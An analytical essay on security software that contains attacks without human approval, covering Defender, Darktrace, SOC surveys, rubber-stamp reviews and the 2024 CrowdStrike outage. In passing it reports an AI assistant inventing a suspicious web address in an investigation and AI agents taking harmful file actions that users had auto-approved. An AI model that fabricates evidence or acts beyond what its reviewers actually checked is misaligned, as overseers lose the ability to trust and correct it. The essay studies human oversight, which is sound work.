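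A newer feature, predictive shielding, acts on parts of the network that the attacker hasn't reached yet. In a case Microsoft (2026) published in March, an attacker used Group Policy, the Windows feature for sending settings to all of an organization's computers, to switch off Defender protections and then distribute ransomware. Defender contained more than a dozen hijacked accounts and machines and restricted Group Policy to keep the attack from spreading. Precision is hard to define for such actions because, if a shielded computer is never attacked, the shield may have worked or the attacker may never have intended to go there.

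### The limits that customers keep

An administrator can exempt particular device groups, users and internet addresses from attack disruption. Microsoft's *Exclude assets from automated responses in automatic attack disruption* tells customers who want to switch it off entirely to open a support case and explain why. In *Disable Defender for Identity Automation*, mtcsb (2024), a customer on Microsoft's forum, asked how to use Defender for Identity for detection only, after finding just a list for exempting users one at a time.

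trackr.live advises companies to let business managers, not only the security team, decide which machines to exempt, because the managers know what an outage would cost. Its examples include a trading-floor workstation and a tablet in an operating room. Each exemption has a cost too, since an attacker who reaches an exempt machine faces no automatic response there.

A person can also undo the software's actions, though Microsoft warns that releasing a machine too early may let the attacker resume. Microsoft has added a column showing which actions are still in force, because customers with many incidents had trouble keeping track.

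Undoing a mistaken isolation can take longer than clicking a button, because someone first has to realize that Defender caused the problem. According to iTnews' *Microsoft trials automatic device isolation from network in Defender for Endpoint*, Windows notifies the user that the device has been cut off, but Macs and Linux machines do not. Those users may tell the help desk only that the network is down. If a laptop is off when Defender decides to isolate it, Defender also keeps trying for up to three days, so an employee who shuts down on Friday evening may lose the connection on Monday morning.

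Other automation can accidentally undo Defender's actions. Microsoft gives the example of a script that regularly checks that every current employee has a working account. During an attack, the script could re-enable an account that Defender has just disabled.

Customers can grant exemptions, release what the product has contained and, with some effort, opt out of autonomous response. But Microsoft sets the precision threshold, chooses the detectors and decides which actions are on by default. A customer who never changes the settings has approved autonomous response mainly by buying the product.

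### QNET second by second

The QNET case is unusual because Microsoft published the time of each step. Of the 128 seconds, Defender took 102 to decide and 26 to act. Its decision, at 09:25:02, took into account that malicious code was already running and that there was no sign it had spread to another machine.

The 128 seconds are counted from the first alert, not from when the attacker got in. The malicious file was opened between 08:30 and 09:22, according to Microsoft's timeline, though a table further down the same page lists the resulting activity at about 09:23:20. If the file was opened at 08:30, the attacker had 53 minutes on the laptop before Defender raised an alert. Microsoft says it stopped the attack before the second piece of malware could establish persistence (a way to survive a restart), but its timeline shows the attacker preparing for persistence before the first alert.

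If an analyst had taken 20 minutes to approve the isolation and the software had then taken the same 26 seconds to carry it out, the laptop would have gone offline at 09:43:46 instead of 09:25:28. How much that delay matters depends on how fast the attacker would have moved to a second machine. CrowdStrike's average of 29 minutes and record of 27 seconds for such a move are both measured from first access, so the comparison has to start when the attacker got in.

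| Attacker got in at | Breakout at record speed | Breakout at average speed | Approval would matter for breakout times of |
|---|---|---|---|
| 08:30 | 08:30:27, too fast for either | 08:59, too fast for either | 55 to 74 minutes |
| 09:22 | 09:22:27, too fast for either | 09:51, both in time | 3.5 to 22 minutes |
| 09:23:20 | 09:23:47, too fast for either | 09:52:20, both in time | 2 to 20 minutes |

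Removing the 20-minute approval would not have changed whether the attacker reached a second machine at either speed. It would have mattered only at speeds in between, or if the attacker had used the extra 18 minutes to steal passwords or files from the laptop. If the attacker did get in at 08:30, earlier detection could have saved far more time than skipping approval did.

The case is also weak evidence of how well QNET's team would have done alone. The company's small SOC relies on Defender for the first five minutes of a serious incident, so without it the team might have taken longer than 20 minutes to respond. But a team that expects software to act has less reason to keep someone watching.

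### Approval as a starter mode

Darktrace's software learns how each device on a network normally behaves and responds when a device departs from that. It can block one type of connection, restrict the device to its usual activity, or quarantine it entirely. Wrongly restricting an employee's laptop to its usual activity does relatively little harm, because the employee can still do most ordinary work. It causes more trouble when the employee has a legitimate reason to do something new.

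In human confirmation mode, Darktrace's software recommends each response and waits for a person to approve it. In active mode, it responds by itself. Customers can also mix the two by limiting autonomous response to certain hours, devices or events. For example, a company could let the software act by itself at night but require approval during office hours.

Darktrace says that many organizations start in human confirmation mode and switch to full autonomy "within weeks". If that's true, customers seem to require approval less as they gain experience with the software. A manager at the New Jersey State Bar Association told the company that winning the team's trust took a little while. Darktrace doesn't report how many customers switch, how many stay in confirmation mode, or how many return to it after a bad experience. It also says that 85% of customers deploy detection and autonomous response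 together, but that figure may include customers in confirmation mode, so the share that lets the software act alone may be lower.

*Containing Cyber Threats with Autonomous Response* (Heinemeyer, 2019) calls confirmation mode "a starter mode" and describes a case in which no one approved the software's recommendations. On the first day, a computer at a Darktrace customer downloaded a suspicious program from a server that no other device on the network had ever contacted. Darktrace's software recommended blocking the connection. When the computer contacted the server again, the software recommended blocking all the computer's outgoing traffic. The infected computer then made over 160,000 failed connection attempts inside the network, looking for other machines to attack.

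Nobody approved a response. After four quiet days, the computer contacted its controllers again. A day later it tried to spread to 38 machines and planted a malicious file on 28 of them. Darktrace eventually detected 40 devices encrypting files. Heinemeyer writes that in active mode the software would have stopped the first download and ended the incident.

That may well be right, but the attack lasted five days. A person who took 20 minutes to approve, or even a working day, could have stopped it before it spread. Heinemeyer doesn't explain why nobody answered. The case is a strong argument against requiring approval when nobody is responsible for giving it, but it isn't evidence that approval is too slow when somebody is.

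In one case from active mode, Darktrace detected ransomware encrypting a customer's files and responded a second later by blocking the computer's unusual connections for five minutes. Only four files had been encrypted by then. The software then quarantined the computer for 24 hours. No person could have approved the first block that quickly, but a person could probably have reviewed the quarantine during those five minutes.

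### When nobody follows up

Time limits on automated responses limit the harm from a mistake, but they also mean that a correct response can expire while the attackers are still in the network. *When Reality Diverges from the Playbook* (Kelly, 2026) describes an attack on a healthcare organization that was using Darktrace's autonomous response. The attackers probably got in during October 2025. The software blocked suspicious connections, but the blocks expired before anyone had removed the attackers, and the attack continued. They copied out more than 80 gigabytes of data in late December and encrypted files in January.

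The tool was allowed to act at machine speed, but this did not protect the customer, because blocking a connection doesn't remove an intruder. Someone still had to find the hijacked accounts and the attackers' ways back in. A longer block would have given the staff more time, but every false positive would also have caused a longer disruption.

*Hiding in Plain Sight* (Evzona, 2026) describes another Darktrace customer that had autonomous response but hadn't fully configured it on the affected devices. The attackers explored the network on the first day and encrypted thousands of files on the fourth. Evzona concludes that "detection was not the limiting factor; response time was". Here too, a person had days to act, but in both cases nobody took responsibility for the alerts.

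### What the vendors leave out

Vendors choose which cases to publish. In these cases from Microsoft and Darktrace, the software either stopped the attack or supposedly would have if the customer had configured it fully or followed up. None describes the software isolating a healthy machine, a mistake that must happen even at 99% precision.

A customer deciding whether to permit autonomous response would want to know how many actions the software takes, how often people reverse them, how long a wrong action lasts and what harm it does. In May 2026, trackr.live noted that Microsoft had published no overall false-positive rates or overall figures for how much sooner attacks end. Even a count of reversals would miss some mistakes, because a wrongly isolated laptop may come back online automatically before anyone investigates.

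gHacks repeats a Microsoft claim that attack disruption prevented 91% of encryption attempts, but only a handful of customers had taken part in the preview. Microsoft also describes an attack in which domain controllers protected by Defender survived while others, running a rival's product, were encrypted. The comparison is interesting because both groups faced the same attacker. It is still one incident that Microsoft selected, and it compares two whole products rather than the same product with and without approval.

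Outside accounts are less favorable. CSO Online's *Microsoft previews automatic device isolation in Defender for Endpoint* (2026) reports a 2025 case in which analysts mistook Defender's own containment measures for a spreading attack and called in senior managers. Enriquez (2026), in *Autonomous Defense Induced Disruption*, warns that attackers could trigger automatic containment to disrupt an organization. Microsoft declined to comment on that paper but told CSO Online that customers should keep attack disruption on and make selective exemptions where needed.

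### AI agents in the security team

The newest products use AI agents for work that analysts used to do between the alert and the response. One is Microsoft Perception, which became generally available in November 2026. Darktrace, a Microsoft partner, said that month that some of Perception's agents simulate attacks, others detect and investigate real ones, and others repair what they find. People set the limits and approve high-impact actions.

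This arrangement gives software more of the work but still requires human approval for high-impact steps. Its effect on oversight depends on which steps count as high-impact and who decides. An analyst who used to read the alerts and logs may now read an agent's summary of them, and a mistake in the summary can lead to a wrong approval.

*Grand Challenges in Agentic AI for Cyber Operations* (Dotterrer, Hauptman and colleagues, 2026), from the Army Cyber Institute at West Point, finds that agents trained by reinforcement learning are good at quick choices, such as which machine to contain, but struggle when a decision depends on context or the network is unfamiliar. This is a reason to keep people involved. Language models may handle context better if they are given access to it.

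### What governments have disclosed

In August 2014, Wired published an interview with Edward Snowden, the former contractor who had leaked documents from the US National Security Agency (NSA). Snowden described MonsterMind, an NSA program that would search internet traffic for the beginnings of a foreign cyberattack. According to the passage reproduced in Statewatch's *USA*, the program would automatically block the attack from entering the country. Zetter (2014), in *Meet MonsterMind, the NSA Bot That Could Wage Cyberwar Autonomously*, reported that it could also be used to strike back.

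The public reports on MonsterMind rest on Snowden's account and describe the program as still under development. The NSA declined to discuss specifics, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *NSA planned automated cyberwarfare program*. The reports are therefore evidence that the NSA was considering automatic counterattack, but not that the agency ever used it.

Snowden objected to the program's monitoring and its counterattacks for different reasons. To recognize attacks at the border, the NSA would need secret access to virtually all private communications coming into the United States from abroad, which would threaten privacy even if the software never struck back. He objected to the counterattacks because attackers can disguise where they are. *Snowden reveals secret NSA cyberwarfare program* (Weaver, 2014) quotes him saying that someone in China could make an attack appear to come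 from Russia.

The defensive AI systems that governments have disclosed have less autonomy. In *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms*, Nayak, Malik and colleagues (2026) looked for government systems that choose their own targets and actions. They report that every publicly disclosed defensive system they found only detects threats and raises alerts, leaving each action to an analyst. Their examples are threat-hunting tools at CISA, the NSA's Turbine systems and pilot projects at the Department of Homeland Security.

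This is limited evidence about what governments do. The researchers name only three examples, and governments have good reasons to keep their most capable systems secret. Turbine is also an odd example, because 2014 news reports based on Snowden's documents described it as a system for automatically controlling large numbers of hacked computers. A government office that buys a commercial security product may get automatic containment with it, whatever its own specialized tools do.

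Having found no autonomous defensive system to assess, Nayak and colleagues invented one. It would log every action, have an emergency stop and be barred from disrupting or destroying anything outside the government's own networks. They rated it from 0 to 1 on five aspects of human control and combined the ratings as follows:

control = 0.25 × understanding + 0.25 × prediction + 0.30 × override + 0.10 × time + 0.10 × audit

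The invented system scored 0.91, above the 0.875 the researchers would require when a target is 85% likely to be civilian. But when three runs of a language model rated the same system, it scored 0.80 to 0.82 and failed. The researchers accept that this leaves open whether any usable system would pass, and they stress that the weights are illustrative.

The formula weights override, the power to stop the system as it acts, three times as heavily as time, which is how long people have before an action becomes irreversible. These weights make sense for weapons, but they seem reversed for isolating a laptop, because being able to undo that action later matters more than being able to interrupt it. Nayak and colleagues recognize this problem and suggest that defensive systems may need a separate standard, with less emphasis on override and more on audit and prediction.

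### Why striking back is different

MonsterMind would have both blocked attacks and retaliated for them, and retaliating requires more information. To isolate a laptop, software has to detect that it is behaving like a hijacked machine, but not who hijacked it. To strike back, software also has to identify the attacker correctly, and attackers often work through other people's computers. A counterattack might disable a hospital server that the attacker had broken into.

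Having to identify the attacker's machine as well as the attack makes mistakes more common. Suppose that 99% of alarms are real and that software identifies the attacker's own machine correctly in 90% of real attacks. About 89% of automatic strikes would then hit the right target, and about one in nine would hit someone else or respond to no attack. The 90% is invented and may be too high, since attackers work hard to hide their location and can learn which signs the software relies on.

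A wrong strike also does more harm, and a time limit can't cap that harm as it can when a tool isolates a laptop. The defender can't restore data it has wiped from a stranger's server, and it doesn't control how the owner reacts. If the owner is a foreign government with its own automatic defenses, each side's software could treat the other's response as a new attack. Several exchanges might take place before people had a chance to intervene.

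Speed also usually matters less when striking back. Once the defender has isolated the infected machines, the attacker can't do much more harm through them, so waiting for a person to approve a counterattack adds little damage. An exception is a flood of junk traffic from outside, which continues until someone filters it or stops its source. Even then, the defender can first filter the traffic on its own network or ask its internet provider to do so.

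When a tool contains an attack on an organization's own network, the organization that bears most of the disruption has also consented to it. A company that lets Defender isolate its laptops has accepted the risk of losing them for a while, but the owner of a server used in someone else's attack hasn't agreed to any action against it. Japan requires an independent panel to approve operations against such servers in advance. This gives the owner some protection, though it would give less if the panel approved a whole class of operations instead of examining each target.

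## Surveys and experiments on human approval in security teams

Product manuals show which actions security software can take without human approval, but not how many teams allow this. Surveys of those teams mostly measure whether policy requires a person to approve an action. In practice, that person may approve it without looking. Even a reviewer who reads every alert carefully may reach the same decision as the software every time, so the review doesn't change any outcomes.

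### What teams say they allow

The most widely quoted figure comes from *The State of AI Cybersecurity 2026* (2026) by Darktrace, which sells autonomous response. Darktrace asked respondents about the "level of AI autonomy in your SOC today". Only 14% chose "high", meaning that AI can act independently and take some remediation actions, while 70% said AI can act with human approval and 13% said it only recommends. AimPoint Group ran the online survey for Darktrace in October and November 2025, with 1,540 respondents in 14 countries. Most were managers or executives, and only 8% were operators, analysts or incident responders.

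Answers differed by job: 18% of security chiefs reported high autonomy, compared with 9% of threat analysts, and only 5% of chiefs said AI only makes recommendations, compared with 27% of analysts. Darktrace suspects that leaders think their organizations are more advanced than they are. But analysts may also underestimate autonomy, since they rarely see the alerts that software has dealt with. If threat analysts are the group listed as 8% of the sample, the 9% of them who reported high autonomy amount to about 11 people.

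In the same survey, 74% said they are limiting AI's autonomy until it can explain its output better, yet 89% said they already have good visibility into its reasoning. Poor explanations may therefore not be the main reason for the limits, and fear of disrupting the business could matter more.

Prophet Security, which sells an AI analyst, got different results from 250 security leaders and practitioners, about 100 of whom run AI in their SOC. *State of AI in the SOC 2026* (Kohgadai, 2026) reports that 57% of these users require a person to review every verdict before an alert is closed. When it comes to taking action, 44% have AI recommend a response and a person carry it out, while 13% limit AI to reading and sorting. Another 30% let AI take low-risk actions by itself, and 13% also let it take medium-risk ones. Nobody reported full autonomy without supervision.

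By that count, 43% of AI users in Prophet's survey let AI take at least some actions alone, about three times Darktrace's 14%. The surveys had different samples and asked different questions. Darktrace asked respondents for one level of AI autonomy for the whole SOC, while Prophet offered automatic low-risk actions as a separate answer. A company that lets AI block internet addresses but requires approval to isolate a server could truthfully report human approval to Darktrace and automatic low-risk actions to Prophet.

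An article published by the Cloud Security Alliance subtracts the 14% from 100% and states that 86% don't allow AI "even small remediation actions" without human oversight. Darktrace's question didn't cover small actions separately, so it doesn't support that claim. The 86% also includes people who weren't sure and people whose SOC gives AI no role in decisions.

### Where the 39% comes from

*2026 SANS AI Survey Insights* (Bromiley, 2026) lists automated incident response among the most common uses of AI, at 39%. The SANS Institute, which trains security staff, surveyed 536 people, and Backslash Security sponsored the survey. Swimlane, which sells security automation, reports the figure as "39% adoption" in *A SOC Leader's Guide to the 2026 SANS AI Survey* (2026) and treats it as a measure of how far practitioners trust AI. However, the figure could include both teams that have AI prepare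 an isolation for a person to approve and teams that let AI isolate the machine without approval.

Other answers in the survey are closer to the question of approval. Among AI users, 7% described their deployment as fully autonomous, with very little oversight. Asked where they were confident in AI decisions without human interaction, 37% of respondents named incident response and 30% named confirming that a threat is real. The second of these is what containment depends on. (Bromiley works at Prophet Security, so the two surveys aren't entirely independent views of the market.)

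Many teams have no approval policy. *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights* (Crowley, 2026), sponsored by the security company Horizon3.ai, covers 444 people who work in security operations. Of these, 79% use AI or machine learning tools, but only 36% have made them a defined part of SOC operations. The other 43% use them outside any defined workflow, where nobody has settled who checks the output. The survey had no question about who approves actions. In Bromiley's survey, 39% said their organization uses generative AI for security tasks informally, with no policy.

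### How approval and automatic blocking coexist

Questions that leave out the word "AI" get very different answers. Lemon (2025) asked in the *SANS 2025 Detection and Response Survey* whether organizations had "integrated automated response mechanisms". Of about 300 respondents, a number implied by the breakdown by industry, 13% said fully, 66% partly and 15% not at all. So 79% had some automated response, while only 14% told Darktrace that same year that their AI acts independently.

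Both can be true if respondents don't count built-in protections as AI acting alone. A security manager may see it as normal product behavior when antivirus deletes files, a mail filter quarantines messages and Defender contains hijacked accounts by default. The same manager may take "AI autonomy" to mean a newer agent that investigates alerts, and require approval for whatever that agent proposes. According to SANS's *The State of Automation in Security Operations* (2024), 52% of organizations had already automated their phishing response.

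A survey of 1,350 decision-makers by Sapio Research for Arctic Wolf, which sells security services, fits this explanation. SecurityInfoWatch's *Arctic Wolf Report Highlights Growing Trust Gap as AI Adoption Accelerates* reports that only 53% trust AI with narrow actions such as blocking malicious internet addresses at a firewall. For decades, firewalls have blocked listed addresses without human approval, so the other 47% probably don't approve each block by hand.

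Still, none of these surveys included a question about what respondents were counting. A better question would be how many accounts and devices the company's software cut off last month before anyone approved the action. An administrator could look up that number.

Digitalisation World's *Exabeam research uncovers AI disconnect between security leaders and practitioners* covers a 2025 survey of 1,000 professionals for the security company Exabeam. In the survey, 29% of teams but only 10% of analysts trusted AI to act on its own. Torq, which also sells security automation, reports in *2026 AI SOC Leadership Report Highlights* (2026) that 72% of security leaders are comfortable with autonomous AI for alerts of medium severity or below, and only 3% want human approval for everything. Although 92% are confident that AI can do containment, only 37% use it for that.

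| Survey | What the question measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Bromiley | Maturity of the deployment, among AI users | 7% fully autonomous |
| Darktrace | Overall AI autonomy in the SOC | 14% let AI act independently |
| Digitalisation World | Trust in AI to act on its own | 29% of teams |
| Kohgadai | Actions AI may take, among AI users | 43% allow some without a person |
| Torq | Comfort with autonomous AI up to medium severity | 72% |
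| Lemon | Automated response of any kind | 79% fully or partly |

### Whether approval is shrinking

Only Lemon's survey included the same question about automated response in both 2024 and 2025. The share of respondents with fully automated response fell from 16% to 13%, while the share with partial automation rose from 64% to 66%. With about 300 respondents, changes that small could easily be chance. The share that typically responds to confirmed threats within seconds fell from 8% to 3%, which is harder to attribute to chance, though different people may have answered each year. Lemon suggests that teams are validating more complex incidents before they act.

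These answers give no sign that human approval was disappearing, even though the average breakout time CrowdStrike reported fell from about 48 minutes to 29 between the same two years. They are also getting old, since active use of AI in security rose from 50% of organizations in 2025 to 78% in 2026, by Bromiley's figures. SANS (2026) has scheduled the next round of Lemon's survey for 9 December 2026.

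The survey could also miss the change most likely to have happened. When Microsoft widens what Defender does by default, the software takes more actions without approval, but a customer whose incident response was already partly automated still gives the same survey answer.

### How long reviewers have

A security team can review everything only if it has enough people. In Kohgadai's survey, the median organization receives about 100 alerts a day, and the median investigation takes about 45 minutes. Investigating every alert at that rate would take 75 hours a day, or more than nine analysts working eight-hour shifts on nothing else. Of the SOCs surveyed, 35% have fewer than ten full-time analysts, who also have to cover weekends and holidays. *SherAgent* (2026), a study of software for investigating attacks, describes a similar workload. It reports hundreds of high-priority alerts a day that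 need manual work, and analysts in its user study took 10 to 20 minutes over each high-severity alert.

Teams cope partly by skipping some alerts. Kohgadai reports that the average organization leaves about 28% of its alerts uninvestigated, and 60% of respondents said an alert they had ignored or never investigated later proved serious. A year earlier, teams left 40% uninvestigated, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *Prophet Security Report Highlights Urgent Need for AI in SOCs*. Prophet sells a remedy for this problem, but the workload follows from its figures regardless of who publishes them.

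An alert also waits a median of 23 minutes before an analyst picks it up, so in a typical team Geer's 20-minute approval window would close before anyone opened the alert. AI can shorten the investigation that follows without taking over the decision, and users in Prophet's survey say it has cut that time by about a third on average.

### Approval in name only

When approval requests arrive faster than people can read them, people start approving them unread. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyzed 290 incident reports about AI agents that work with users' files. Failures of user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those 105, the user had switched on automatic approval, often because the alternative was answering hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt did not show what the action would do. For example, a request to run an installation script looks routine,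 but approving it authorizes whatever code the script contains.

These users weren't security analysts, and a collection of incidents leaves out every case where a user stopped something harmful. But SOC analysts also get too many requests, with too little information in each.

Analysts can also check less because the software is accurate. In a simulation described in *A Unified Framework for Human AI Collaboration in Security Operations Centers* (2025), analysts at first verified every suggestion from an AI assistant by hand. As it proved accurate, they began stepping in only when necessary. The researchers regard this as a sensible way to match autonomy to reliability, and it may well be. But a company where this happens might still promise in its written policy that a person checks everything.

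*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) likewise argues that an AI agent in finance has more autonomy than its settings imply if people approve its actions as a formality. It proposes measuring how long approvals take and how often reviewers edit or reject a proposal. It also recommends planting wrong proposals to see whether reviewers notice, and blocking any that are approved before they can do harm. A SOC could do this by occasionally asking its analysts to approve isolating a healthy server. If a team approved nine out of ten such requests, its approval step would provide very little human oversight.

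### What analysts changed in a working SOC

The best recent evidence on practice is *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026), which describes 14 months of fieldwork at a large university. Two researchers worked as analysts in the university's security operations center (SOC) and built an AI assistant for it. The assistant investigates an alert, gives a verdict and recommends what to do. It can read the SOC's systems but can't change them. Six experienced analysts chose when to use it, and the study compared the assistant's drafts with the reports the analysts filed on 108 real alerts between April and July 2026.

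The analysts reused all or part of the assistant's text in 91% of the reports, but kept its verdict in only 67% and its recommendation in 69%. On 34 alerts, they kept most of the investigation but deleted the recommended action. In at least two of these, the action had already been taken. Results differed sharply depending on the assistant's conclusion.

| Assistant's verdict | Alerts | Analyst gave the same verdict | Analyst deleted the recommended action |
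|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | 38 | 38 | 0 |
| Uncertain | 40 | 12 | 24 |
| Malicious | 30 | 22 | 10 |

If the assistant had been able to carry out its own recommendations, it would have acted in about 30 cases where the analysts decided against acting, which is evidence that human approval changed outcomes. The analysts often decided differently because of local knowledge. Fifteen of the alerts that the assistant called uncertain and analysts closed as benign came from one detection rule, which flags a service that makes a private computer reachable from the internet. The analysts knew that students at the university routinely set up such connections.

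In seven cases, the assistant labeled an alert malicious and the analyst labeled it benign. Banstola and colleagues consider only one a clear error by the assistant, which had mistaken an example in the alert's documentation for malware found on the machine. Either label was plausible in the other six. In another case, the assistant invented a suspicious web address, and the analyst discovered this only by asking where it had come from.

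The analysts never added an action that the assistant had not recommended, and they agreed with all 38 of its benign verdicts. All 38 may have been right, since most alerts are false. Even if one benign verdict in 100 were wrong, a set of 38 would have a 68% chance of containing no errors, so the agreement shows little about whether these analysts would catch a missed attack. Nobody independently re-investigated the alerts, and the analysts had chosen which ones to give the assistant.

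The study also suggests how to keep review from becoming too slow. Analysts hardly used the assistant at first and wanted to verify its findings themselves. After the researchers added screenshots of the original sources, use rose to about 48% of all tickets over the last four weeks. The two heaviest users closed tickets in a median of 9.9 and 7.6 minutes, compared with their own estimates of 10 to 20 and about 15 minutes by hand. The third took a median of 20.6 minutes, compared with their own estimate of 8 minutes for a routine ticket. By the end, one analyst told the researchers, "I don't work tickets without the Companion." Banstola and colleagues think the analysts stayed careful partly because the tool was unofficial and they used it at their own risk, so they might check less if management approved it.

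### Errors that review misses

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on automated advice. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarizes research that divides the resulting mistakes into errors of commission, in which people follow wrong advice, and errors of omission, in which they miss a problem the software did not flag. An approval step can prevent errors of commission, such as isolating a healthy machine, but it doesn't help with an attack for which the software never proposes a response.

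*Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (2025) concerns software that sorts suspicious emails and closes those it judges harmless, so analysts review only the ones it judges malicious. To study how people respond to its mistakes, the researchers gave 167 outside analysts a queue of 25 emails and planted errors that lowered the agent's accuracy to 80%. At that accuracy, one in five malicious emails would be closed without a person seeing it. The real agent is more accurate, but no analyst is asked to check the malicious emails it wrongly closes.

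Most teams wouldn't know how many attacks they miss this way, because only 25% of respondents in Bromiley's survey track the share of real threats that their AI catches. About two-thirds said that an AI security tool had led their team in the wrong direction at least once in the past year, and 9% said it had happened more than 20 times. In those cases, human review either failed or came too late to prevent the wasted effort.

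More human review can reduce the number of attacks a team stops. *Toward Responsible AI-Augmented Cyber Defense* (2026) simulated a team whose analysts judge 90% of alerts correctly. When the analysts had time to review only a few alerts, the system as a whole caught 97.1% of attacks and acted on 12.6% of harmless events. When they reviewed every alert, it caught only 88.5% of attacks, because they dismissed some real ones, but it acted on 0.7% of harmless events.

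Whether that is a good trade depends on how rare attacks are. With ten attacks among 100,000 harmless events, full review would prevent about 11,900 wrongful actions and let through roughly one more attack. If each wrongly isolated laptop cost $200, review would be worth it unless a missed attack cost more than about $2.8 million. But analysts would have to read about 14,300 false alarms, which at ten minutes each would take nearly 2,400 hours. The 90% accuracy is also an assumption, and analysts would probably be less accurate when tired from reading so many false alarms.

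Better explanations, which 74% of Darktrace's respondents are waiting for, may not solve this. According to research summarized in *Trusting the Tool*, explanations can make people rely on AI more even when it is wrong. They help when checking the output is much easier than doing the task alone, as with the screenshots at the university. Asking people to decide before they see the AI's recommendation also reduces over-reliance, but it loses much of the time the AI was supposed to save.

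### Reviewers who cannot judge the work

In July 2025, ProPublica reported that Microsoft had for years used engineers in China to help maintain cloud systems for the US Defense Department. The engineers weren't allowed to access the systems directly, so every step went through Americans with security clearances, known as "digital escorts", who entered the commands for them. Many escorts had far less technical skill than the engineers they supervised. One told ProPublica that the escorts trusted the engineers not to be doing anything malicious but couldn't tell.

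Microsoft said it trained the escorts and followed government requirements. ProPublica did not show that anyone had used the arrangement to break in. Within days of the report, Microsoft stopped using engineers in China for this work.

The escort's position resembles that of an analyst who approves an AI-written command without understanding it, although the engineers were people and the purpose was to satisfy access rules rather than to respond quickly. An escort could refuse an obviously strange request, and having a witness may have deterred some misconduct. But a harmful command that looked like routine maintenance would probably have gone through. More time to decide would not have helped much, because the escorts lacked the knowledge to judge the commands.

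*I know it's not right, but that's what it said to do* (2025) reports a small pilot experiment on security advice from chatbots that supports the same conclusion. Some participants followed wrong advice despite having doubts, and one participant's results suggested that people unfamiliar with a topic are less likely to have doubts. A survey like Darktrace's would count an escort's keystrokes as human approval, the same as a review by the university analysts, who deleted a third of the assistant's recommendations.

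## Incidents in which automatic defense caused the damage

Security software runs on nearly every computer in a large organization and can stop other programs, so a mistake in it can do more damage than most attacks. The largest such mistake so far happened on 19 July 2024, when a CrowdStrike update crashed millions of Windows machines.

### How one update crashed 8.5 million machines

CrowdStrike's EDR product, Falcon, puts a program called a sensor on each computer. In 2024, the company released new sensor code in stages, first to its own staff, then to early adopters, then to everyone else, and customers could stay one or two versions behind. But it sent rules describing new attack techniques, which it calls Rapid Response Content, to all customers at once, 10 to 12 times a day, and customers could not delay them.

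The argument for speed shaped how CrowdStrike released its rules. The company classed them as configuration data rather than code, and its *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024) says their purpose is to respond to new threats "at operational speed". In written testimony for a U.S. House of Representatives hearing in September 2024, Adam Meyers said the company follows the OODA loop, a military method of observing, orienting, deciding and acting faster than the opponent, and linked this to stopping attackers within the breakout time.

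The July update dealt with named pipes, a Windows feature that lets programs exchange data. The Stack's *Fuzzing and staggering CrowdStrike post mortem suggests testing lessons learned* quotes an earlier CrowdStrike statement that the update targeted malicious pipes newly seen in common attack tools. The company's later review describes the purpose as gathering data on "possible novel threat techniques", which sounds less urgent.

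CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a type of rule the company introduced in February 2024. These rules had 21 fields, but the sensor supplied only 20 values to compare with them. Testing missed the mismatch partly because the test rules had a wildcard in the 21st field. A wildcard accepts any value, so the sensor never tried to read the missing one. The first four rules sent to customers also worked.

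On 19 July, CrowdStrike sent out two more rules, one of which required a specific value in the 21st field. The Content Validator, a checking program built on the assumption that the sensor would supply 21 values, had passed the rule. The sensor then tried to read a 21st value from a list of 20, read past the end of the list in memory and crashed.

When CrowdStrike's sensor crashed, Windows crashed too, because part of the sensor runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system. A fault in an ordinary program usually stops only that program, but one in the kernel can stop the whole machine. Security companies accept this risk because running in the kernel lets their software monitor everything on the machine and makes it harder for an intruder to switch the software off. The sensor also loads early during startup, to catch malware that loads early too, so many machines crashed again each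 time they restarted.

Running the new rule on a few test machines would probably have exposed the fault within minutes. CrowdStrike says it did not do this because the rule type had passed a stress test in March, the earlier rules had worked, and the company trusted the validator, the program that had approved the new rule.

### Recovery by hand

The faulty file was live for 78 minutes, from 04:09 to 05:27 UTC. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that it affected 8.5 million machines, less than 1% of all Windows machines. Many of them belonged to airlines, hospitals and emergency services. According to PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Grill CrowdStrike on IT Outage and Cybersecurity Gaps*, airlines canceled 3,000 flights and delayed 11,800 more, and hospitals canceled surgeries. The insurer Parametrix estimated losses of $5.4 billion for the largest US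 companies alone.

Withdrawing the file didn't help machines that crashed before they could download the corrected version. Some downloaded it after a restart, especially on a wired connection. For others, according to GeekWire's *CrowdStrike outage hits 8.5M Windows devices*, someone had to start the machine in safe mode, which loads only the essentials, and delete the file. If the disk was encrypted, that person might also need a recovery key. A congressman from Mississippi pointed out that rural offices could wait days for a technician. Meanwhile, criminals sent out fake repair manuals and tools that contained malware.

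CrowdStrike introduced automated repairs on 22 July. About 97% of its Windows sensors were online again by 24 July and 99% by 29 July, so undoing a 78-minute mistake took up to ten days. The undo buttons and time limits on containment tools work only if the machine can still run the software that carries them out.

The outage was closer to a pre-authorized response, because customers had given CrowdStrike standing permission to change their defenses without asking. It wasn't an autonomous response in the strict sense, since the sensor did not select a shutdown as a response. When asked at the hearing whether AI had decided to launch the update, Meyers said no and described a routine process.

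Asking administrators to approve each update might not have helped, because they would have seen a routine rule about named pipes and had no reason to reject it. But an administrator who took two hours to answer would have avoided the crash, because machines that came online after 05:27 were unaffected. A delay can protect a customer even if nobody reviews the update, as long as other machines run it first.

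### What staged release costs in speed

CrowdStrike now releases its rules in the same stages as its sensor code. The company watches for crashes and bursts of false alarms at each stage and withdraws the rule if it finds any. It has also corrected the miscount, added checks to the validator and the sensor, and begun testing every rule before release. CrowdStrike's *One Year Later* (2025) reports that the sensor can now detect repeated crashes and switch to safe mode without human help.

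Suppose a staged rollout sent each rule to a first group of outside customers, with 1% of the machines, an hour before everyone else. A fault like the one in July would crash about 85,000 machines instead of 8.5 million, but the other 99% would get every good rule an hour later.

It is harder to tell how much speed CrowdStrike has given up. The root-cause analysis mentions "bake-in time" between stages but doesn't give its length. The company still released 10 to 12 updates a day in September 2024, according to IT Brew's *CrowdStrike exec apologizes to Congress for July outage* (2024). Meyers told Congress that the company would keep updating as often as the threats required.

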